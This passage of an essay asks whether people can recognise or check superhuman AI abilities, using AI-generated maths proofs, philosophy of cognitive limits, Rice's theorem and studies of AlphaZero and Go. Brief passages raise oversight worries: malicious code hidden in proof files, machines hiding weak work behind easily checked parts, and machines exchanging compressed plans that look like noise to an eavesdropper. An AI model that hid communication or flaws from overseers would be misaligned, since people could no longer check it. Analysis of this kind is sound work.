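On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, sorted into 372 families of related results. The company said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and that it had put "many of the proofs" into Lean. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. That figure partly answers Terence Tao's complaint about companies that publish only their successes.

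Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Mathematicians would have to find any errors in the rest by reading, and OpenAI said that some of those results could have problems.

The manuscripts include claims about famous questions, such as the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science. As of early October, mathematicians had not confirmed these claims, and the advisory group OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed them, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

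At a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, mathematicians complained that AI companies were flooding the field with nearly unreadable papers and keeping other details secret. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, said the companies were doing only one part of the job.

Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced another result, on Yang–Mills theory, but withheld the proof. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium Prize Problem on it has two parts, and OpenAI claimed to have solved the first, which is to show that the theory is mathematically sound. OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess the claim, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports. They had checked that the Lean version of the proof, about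 a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, which is 1,147 pages long.

These physicists could give a good reason for accepting the result, even though they couldn't fully follow the reasoning behind it and nobody had solved the problem before. The measurement argument implies that they should have been unable to judge it.

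### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest case came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had completed with Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean with a four-page note and no conventional paper.

The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) They had checked four things:

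- The formal statement is correct. It is part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory have vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people had done this and got the same result.
- The code proves that statement and no other. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

They ran the last check on a plain export of the proof, so that malicious code hidden in the original files couldn't interfere. This precaution makes sense for any proof by a machine cleverer than its judges. Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, as long as set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound.

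In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that one independent checker went through the whole exported proof in less than 28 minutes. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool made by the company whose model had helped to write the proof, so it matters that others repeated them.

Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* said that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming the formal statement, but the communities' certificate covers this point. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said he was 98 or 99% confident in the proof.

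Alpöge doesn't fully understand the proof. He wrote that he had chosen the approach and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. He warned that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". So he noticed and acknowledged that a machine was ahead of him in his own field, although as an Anthropic employee he had an interest in saying so.

The case also shows that a theorem can be true even when an argument for it is flawed. The Riemann hypothesis is that a quantity called the real part is exactly 1/2 at all the important points where a certain function equals zero. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts contains an argument for a weaker claim, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The hypothesis implies this claim, so Alpöge's proof confirms the manuscript's conclusion even if the manuscript's argument turns out to be wrong.

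By late November 2026, the main claims stood as follows.

| Claim | Lean version | Has anyone outside confirmed the formal statement? | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI) | Yes | Hansen thinks that it matches the problem | Review of the written proof, and Clay's verdict |
| 372 families of results (OpenAI) | About 42% of the main results in October | No general confirmation | Review of most of the manuscripts |
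| Soundness of Yang–Mills theory (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes, five physicists | The written proof |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | Yes | Yes, the Lean and Mathlib communities | A proof that people can read |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge, with AI) | Incomplete evidence | No | A file of numerical data that a key step depends on |

Mathematicians disagreed about how much a proof is worth if nobody understands it. Brian Conrad of Stanford called releasing such a proof "frankly completely outrageous". Maynard said that people had really wanted to know why the hypothesis was true, since almost nobody had doubted it. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin." All three can be right, because the proof checker shows that the result is correct, but mathematicians still have to find out whether the machine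 reached it through a deep new idea or through 17 million lines of drudgery. Alpöge himself said that the code "is full of garbage".

### Questions without a cheap check

Mathematics is unusually easy to check. In medicine and materials science, as the Hindustan Times points out, no program can certify an answer that nobody can explain. People can test a drug or an alloy without understanding why it works, though the test may be slow and expensive. Strategy, policy, taste and long-range forecasts are even harder to check.

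People can usually try a strategy only once. If a company follows a machine's plan and prospers, its directors can't see how it would have done under their own. A chess player who doubts an engine's advice can replay the position repeatedly, but a government can't refight a war to test a different strategy. Long-range forecasts do get a clear result, but often too late to be useful.

Formal proof can't settle policy questions either. An economist could write a model in Lean and prove that, under its assumptions, a higher minimum wage doesn't reduce employment. Lean would confirm that the conclusion follows, but only evidence about real employers could show whether the assumptions are true. Even people who agreed about all the effects might disagree about whether the policy was good, because they want different things.

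Even in mathematics, a checker can't assess taste, because there is no test of taste apart from somebody's judgement. Lean can confirm that hundreds of OpenAI's theorems are true, but it can't show which of them were worth proving. Mathematicians might be unable to distinguish a machine with much better taste than theirs from one with bad taste, because both might choose problems that looked pointless to them.

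People can still check parts of such work. They can verify the arithmetic in a business plan, look up the studies that a policy paper cites, and test a forecaster's answers for contradictions. These checks will catch careless mistakes, but a plan with perfect arithmetic can still be a bad plan. The machine may also be most reliable at the parts that are easiest to check, which would make the rest of its work look better than it is.

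A good record in mathematics is also weak evidence of ability in other fields, because the abilities of AI systems are so uneven. Someone who trusted a machine's advice on foreign policy because it had proved the Riemann hypothesis would be repeating Kasparov's mistake of 1989, when he tied winning at chess to writing great plays. She would need a reason to trust that advice because, unlike the machine's next proof, it couldn't be checked in Lean.

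## Abilities that humans may be unable to conceive

Some philosophers think there may be things that people can't form any idea of. If a machine had an ability of that kind, nobody would know to test for it. By contrast, someone who can't tell whether a machine's foreign policy is good still knows what a foreign policy is for.

### Overlooked, out of reach or beyond grasp

When people say that a machine's ability is "beyond us", they may be making any of three claims.

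- *It is overlooked.* Nobody has thought of it, though people would understand it at once if someone mentioned it.
- *It is out of reach.* People could not have found it without help, but they could learn it from someone who had.
- *It is beyond grasp.* People could not understand it even if someone showed it to them and explained it patiently.

Only an ability that people cannot grasp makes recognition doubtful in principle, because they can judge the other two kinds once they have learnt about them. In an excerpt published by the Santa Fe Institute, the physicist David Wolpert says he suspects that his dog cannot imagine that its metal food can is made from processed rocks. Showing the dog a mine and then a smelter wouldn't help it understand.

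The AI theory website Arbital gives the example of someone in the tenth century guessing how people a thousand years later will cool their houses. He might suggest moving somewhere colder, or diverting a stream through the living room. He wouldn't suggest an air conditioner, because it relies on a connection between pressure and temperature that nobody then knew. Even if he had an exact drawing of one, he would have no reason to expect it to cool anything.

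But if someone switched the air conditioner on, he would feel the cold air and know that its makers could do something he couldn't, though he had no idea how. He could also have learnt the physics, given a good teacher and a few years.

People who can't understand a machine's method can still test it if they understand what it achieves, as the colour-blind man tested his friend. Testing no longer works when they can't understand the achievement either.

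### Reasons to expect limits

In a 1989 paper, *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term *cognitive closure*. A mind is closed to something if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that thing.

1. Every animal's mind forms concepts in particular ways, which depend on its biology.
2. These leave out things that are real. A monkey, for example, can't form the concept of an electron.
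3. Humans are animals, and their minds are biological products too.
4. Therefore there are probably real things that humans can't form concepts of.

McGinn thought that humans cannot conceive of whatever connects the brain with consciousness. People know consciousness by looking inward, which tells them nothing about the brain. They know the brain through their senses, which don't show them consciousness. In his view, neither method reveals the connection, although it is entirely natural and might be obvious to a different kind of mind.

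The general argument is weakest where it infers human limits from those of monkeys. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional space, but mathematicians prove theorems about it, and people have the concept of a radio wave without being able to sense one. Perhaps monkeys cannot conceive of electrons because they lack one very general ability, such as defining new terms in a language. If so, their limits are poor evidence about the limits of a species that has that ability.

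Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that the idea of such limits at least makes sense. People with a permanent mental age of nine can't understand some things that others know, such as the general theory of relativity. If everyone in the world were like this, relativity would still be true, though no one could ever understand it. If one of these people speculated that some truths were beyond them all, she would be right. Nagel saw no reason to assume that actual humans are in a better position.

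This is a good reply to anyone who says that talk of truths beyond human grasp is meaningless. It doesn't show that such truths exist, or that a machine could reach them. It also allows that humans could recognise an ability they can't understand. A nine-year-old who will never understand relativity can use a satellite navigation system, which has to correct its clocks for relativistic effects, and can see that it shows the right location when she is at her own front door.

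In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, Wolpert (2022) distinguishes what people can't know from what they can't conceive. Nobody will find out what Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday, but everyone understands the question. Wolpert is interested in limits that nobody could describe. He therefore sets aside results such as Gödel's, which show that some mathematical questions have no answer within a given set of axioms, because people can state these limits exactly. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, can't conceive of a question, and Wolpert asks whether there is something that people can't conceive of in the same way.

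Wolpert suspects that there are things humans can't conceive of, because people do most of their difficult thinking with the help of language, and he emphasises "how horribly limited human language is". He extends the worry to mathematics, because mathematicians have to write it down in a language too. Nobody can support this suspicion with an example, since anyone who could describe the missing thing would have conceived of it. The evidence therefore has to be indirect, and most of it comes from animals.

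He also suggests that some of what people call random may have an order that they can't conceive. This idea is partly testable. Physicists think that nothing determines when a particular radioactive atom decays. If a machine predicted which of 20 atoms would decay within their half-life (the time in which each has an even chance of decaying) and got all 20 right, the odds against luck would be about a million to one. Physicists would know that it had found an order in the decays, even if they couldn't understand its explanation. But if the machine made no predictions and used the order for a purpose they couldn't recognise, the decays would still look random to them.

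### A language that nobody could translate

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued against the idea of a completely alien way of thinking. Some writers had claimed that different cultures, or scientists of different periods, see the world through concepts that can't be translated into each other. Davidson pointed out that these writers went on to explain the supposedly untranslatable concepts in English.

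His argument can be set out in four steps.

1. To have grounds for calling some behaviour a language, an observer must be able to work out what the speakers mean and believe.
2. She can only do this by assuming that they are right about most things, as she sees them. If they make a certain noise whenever it rains, she takes it to mean "rain", and doesn't suppose that they mean "sunshine" and are always wrong.
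3. In doing so, she translates a good part of what they say.
4. Therefore, if she can't translate any of it, she has no grounds for calling it a language.

Linear A, the script of ancient Crete, supports Davidson's view, even though scholars are confident that it is writing but cannot decipher it. They are confident because they partly understand it. They can make out numbers, and many of the signs resemble those of a later script that they can read.

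Davidson also concluded that no sense can be made of a language, or a set of concepts, wholly different from ours. This is a much stronger claim than step 4, because something may be a language even if a person has no grounds for calling it one. Davidson tried to justify the stronger claim by arguing that we understand what it would be for a foreign sentence to be true only through being able to translate it. Nagel replied that this makes what exists depend on what people can understand. His example of the nine-year-olds shows how odd that is, because a philosopher among them could use Davidson's argument to conclude that relativity made no sense.

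Davidson's argument implies that humans won't meet a mind they can recognise as brilliant but can't understand at all, because they wouldn't recognise it as a mind. The argument therefore offers little reassurance to anyone who worries that humans will fail to recognise a brilliant mind. If step 4 is right, a wholly unintelligible ability might exist, and people would take it for noise.

People can mistake a meaningful signal for noise even when nothing mysterious is going on. A well-compressed computer file looks almost random to anyone who can't unpack it. If two machines exchanged their plans in compressed form, someone tapping the line would hear what seemed like random noise. She could block the signal and see whether the machines did worse at their task. If they did, she would have evidence that the signal carried information, even if she couldn't understand it. But she would need to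 know what the task was and what doing worse at it would look like.

Complete unintelligibility also seems unlikely in current AI systems, because they learn from human writing and converse in human languages. Davidson's argument is weakest against partial failures, in which a machine makes sense on most subjects but not on some. For example, the physicists who assessed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof couldn't fully follow it, but they knew what it was a proof of.

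According to the Santa Fe Institute, Wolpert ends by suggesting that people might get past their limits through contact with an alien intelligence, or by building a computer that investigates what its makers can't comprehend. The computer would then have to report back. Davidson considered a similar arrangement, in which we can translate the language of Saturn, and the Saturnians can translate the language of Pluto, but we can't translate Plutonian ourselves. He asked how we could tell that the Saturnians were translating. People who relied on a chain of machines, each explaining a cleverer one, would have the same difficulty once they reached a machine they couldn't understand themselves.

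### Whether anything explicable is beyond us

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that no explanation is beyond human grasp. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people "universal explainers". Any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another one can, if it has enough time and memory. Deutsch argues that human brains are universal in this way, so a superior mind could differ from ours only in speed and memory, and people can make up for both with paper, computers and patience. He thinks that claiming some things are explicable but forever beyond human understanding is much like appealing to the supernatural.

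Deutsch's argument doesn't show that someone who can carry out a computation can also understand it. John Searle's example of a man who answers notes in Chinese by looking up the replies illustrates the difference, whether or not it succeeds as an argument about machines. Given enough time, a clerk with a pencil could work through every step of a superior mind's thinking, each of them simple, and still might have no idea what it had been about. Deutsch can answer that people don't just follow steps but also make up and criticise explanations, and that nothing limits what they can explain in this way. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the fact about computers.

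Nagel's nine-year-olds are a hard case for Deutsch. If they too are universal, they should be able to understand relativity eventually, given enough notebooks. If they aren't, there is a threshold between them and ordinary adults, and Deutsch needs a reason to think there isn't another one above us. He already accepts one threshold, because he thinks people are universal explainers and other apes aren't. His reason for denying a higher one is that nothing can be more universal than a universal explainer. This is a good reason if people can explain anything, but Nagel and McGinn doubt that they can.

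Even if Deutsch is right, understanding something may take more time than anyone has. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge completed with Claude is 17 million lines long. A mathematician who spent ten seconds on each line and worked 2,000 hours a year would need almost 24 years to read it once, and by the end she would have forgotten most of the beginning. The proof is within her grasp in Deutsch's sense, since every line follows from earlier ones by rules she knows, but it may as well be beyond it unless somebody finds a shorter version or a way to summarise it. This practical limit matters more than the philosophical one to someone who has to judge a machine within her own lifetime.

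### What Rice's theorem rules out

Another argument is an attempted mathematical proof that nobody could recognise a superintelligent machine. It uses a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 about properties that depend only on a program's answers, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether it has the property.

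To see why, suppose somebody has a perfect tester for superintelligence, and $S$ is a superintelligent program. Take any other program, $P$, and ask whether it ever finishes running.

1. Write a new program, $Q$, which first runs $P$ and, once $P$ has finished, behaves exactly like $S$.
2. If $P$ finishes, $Q$ gives the same answers as $S$, so it is superintelligent.
3. If $P$ runs for ever, $Q$ never answers anything, so it isn't.
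4. The tester's verdict on $Q$ therefore reveals whether $P$ will finish.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can reveal this for every program. So the perfect tester can't exist.

The proof is correct, but it works just as well with "can add" in place of "superintelligent". No procedure can decide for every program whether it adds correctly, yet people can easily tell that a pocket calculator does. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, including those designed to defeat it, but it doesn't prevent people from judging a particular program.

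For example, a programmer could write a program that searches for an exception to the Riemann hypothesis and stops if it finds one. Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs stop. But if the new proof of the hypothesis is right, mathematicians have shown, by studying this one case, that there are no exceptions and the program will run for ever.

The theorem also does not account for time. $Q$ might run $P$ for a billion years before giving its first reply, and nobody would call that superintelligent. If the definition requires a machine to answer each of a thousand questions within an hour, a tester can ask them and wait. The questions only sample what the machine can do, so the tester may still be wrong about the rest, but that is a familiar problem in designing tests.

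Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, used the theory of computation to argue a related point, that strictly containing a superintelligence would require a simulation that is impossible in theory as well as in practice. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes a later version of their work. He concludes that Rice's theorem can't in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being intelligent or moral, so deciding this isn't necessarily impossible. Even if Fox is wrong, the theorem gives no reason to expect people to misjudge the few machines anyone actually builds.

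### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knew

Games provide some evidence about whether people can grasp what a superior machine has learnt. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the patterns inside the program.

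In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that were unfamiliar to people and tried to teach them. They didn't know in advance what these concepts would be, so they needed a way to find them without naming them.

When AlphaZero considers a position, its network turns the board into a long list of numbers, $z$. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as another list of the same length, $v$. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, written $v \cdot z$, gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. They then compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse one that it had considered and rejected. In the simplest case, they looked for a $v$ that scored the preferred line at least as high at every step $t$:

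$$v \cdot z_t^{\text{preferred}} \ge v \cdot z_t^{\text{rejected}}$$

Many lists satisfy this, so they chose one with the smallest total size, which makes most of its entries zero. The result is a rough guess at why AlphaZero made its choice.

Schut and colleagues filtered these guesses because most were useless for their purpose. Some represented things that chess players already knew, and others applied to only one position.

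- *Difficulty.* They used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, of somewhat different strength, disagreed about the best move.
- *Teachability.* They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in a concept's positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
- *Novelty.* They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games described the concept better than patterns from human games did. This removed 27.1% of the rest, so fewer than 2% of the concepts survived both of the last two stages.

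Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then took part. In an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the researchers thank Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with the moves AlphaZero would have played, but with no explanation in words and no labels showing which puzzles shared a concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

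| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose the natural move for White, bringing a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero moves the bishop further forward, where a black pawn can chase it away, and retreats to the natural square only after the pawn advances. The pawn's advance weakens the cover around Black's king, which justifies a detour that seems to waste time. In one line of play, White can then give up the queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not advanced. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before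 the lesson and two of four afterwards.

Other lessons failed. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about valuing space above material, then chose a different move in a later puzzle on the same theme. Of the 13 concepts, the players did better on eight after the lesson, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain, 0.85 puzzles per concept, is statistically significant. The count of concepts is weaker evidence, because if gains and losses were equally likely, at least eight of the ten results that changed would be gains about 5% of the time. The researchers describe the result as a proof of concept because so few players of this standard exist.

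The study also had no comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles. After seeing a dozen surprising answers, a grandmaster might look harder for surprising moves in general, without having learnt the concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think top players search for unobvious ideas anyway. A puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move. The grandmasters often mentioned that move in their comments on the later puzzles but decided against it, so the scores may understate what they had learnt.

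If the grandmasters did learn these ideas, the ideas were not beyond grasp, but it is hard to say whether they were overlooked or out of reach. The bishop move seems to have been overlooked, because the grandmaster knew every part of it and only the combination was new. Other ideas may have been out of reach, since generations of strong players had studied chess without finding them.

The experiment couldn't have found an idea beyond human grasp, because Schut and colleagues discarded every concept they couldn't teach to a weaker version of AlphaZero. People might still be able to learn the rejected 97.6%, many of which may have been trivial. To learn more, someone would have to try teaching grandmasters the rejected concepts that did improve AlphaZero's play. If even one grandmaster learned a concept, that would show it was within human grasp. Repeated failures wouldn't prove it was beyond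 people, because the teaching might have been poor. In this experiment, the grandmasters had only a few examples of each concept and a fixed amount of time.

### Go players after AlphaGo

A much larger body of evidence comes from professional Go, where players have been able to learn from superhuman programs since soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game.

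The researchers scored every move with KataGo, a superhuman Go program. KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after his move and after the move it would have made itself, and the score was 100 minus the difference. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance of winning and the player's gave 52%, the player's move scored 97. The researchers counted a game as more novel the earlier it reached a sequence of moves that nobody had played before.

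The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years. After 2016 it rose sharply, and players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before the change, novel moves were worse than other moves by about 0.6 points on average. Afterwards, novel moves had improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by about 0.6, so the gap almost disappeared.

They might simply have memorised what the programs played, which would show little about what they could understand. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways.

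- About 60% of the players' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so there was nothing to recite. Players still improved between moves 21 and 50.
- Players also replied better just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's choice, when any memorised sequence would have been broken.
- When the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the historical record, as if they had come before 2016, the rise in human novelty hardly changed. The players therefore weren't just repeating those games.

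These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but they don't show how much the players understood. A player can pick up a general habit from a program, such as attacking a certain corner early, and use it in new positions without knowing why it works. Shin and colleagues also leave open whether the programs caused the improvement, though the timing makes that the obvious explanation.

As with the chess puzzles, this is evidence that some of the ideas behind a superhuman program's play were only overlooked or out of reach. Professionals had made little progress in 66 years without help, but they improved within a few years of seeing a stronger player's moves. Their improvement is weaker evidence about what they haven't learnt. The best programs still beat them, and nobody knows whether the programs' remaining advantage comes from faster calculation, from ideas that people will learn in time,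 or from ideas that people could never learn.

The study also relied on a superhuman program, KataGo, to show that people had improved. Results of games between professionals couldn't have shown this, because one player still loses when both get better. KataGo may be biased towards players who imitate such programs, but its evaluations have some independent support, since programs that use such evaluations to choose moves beat professionals.
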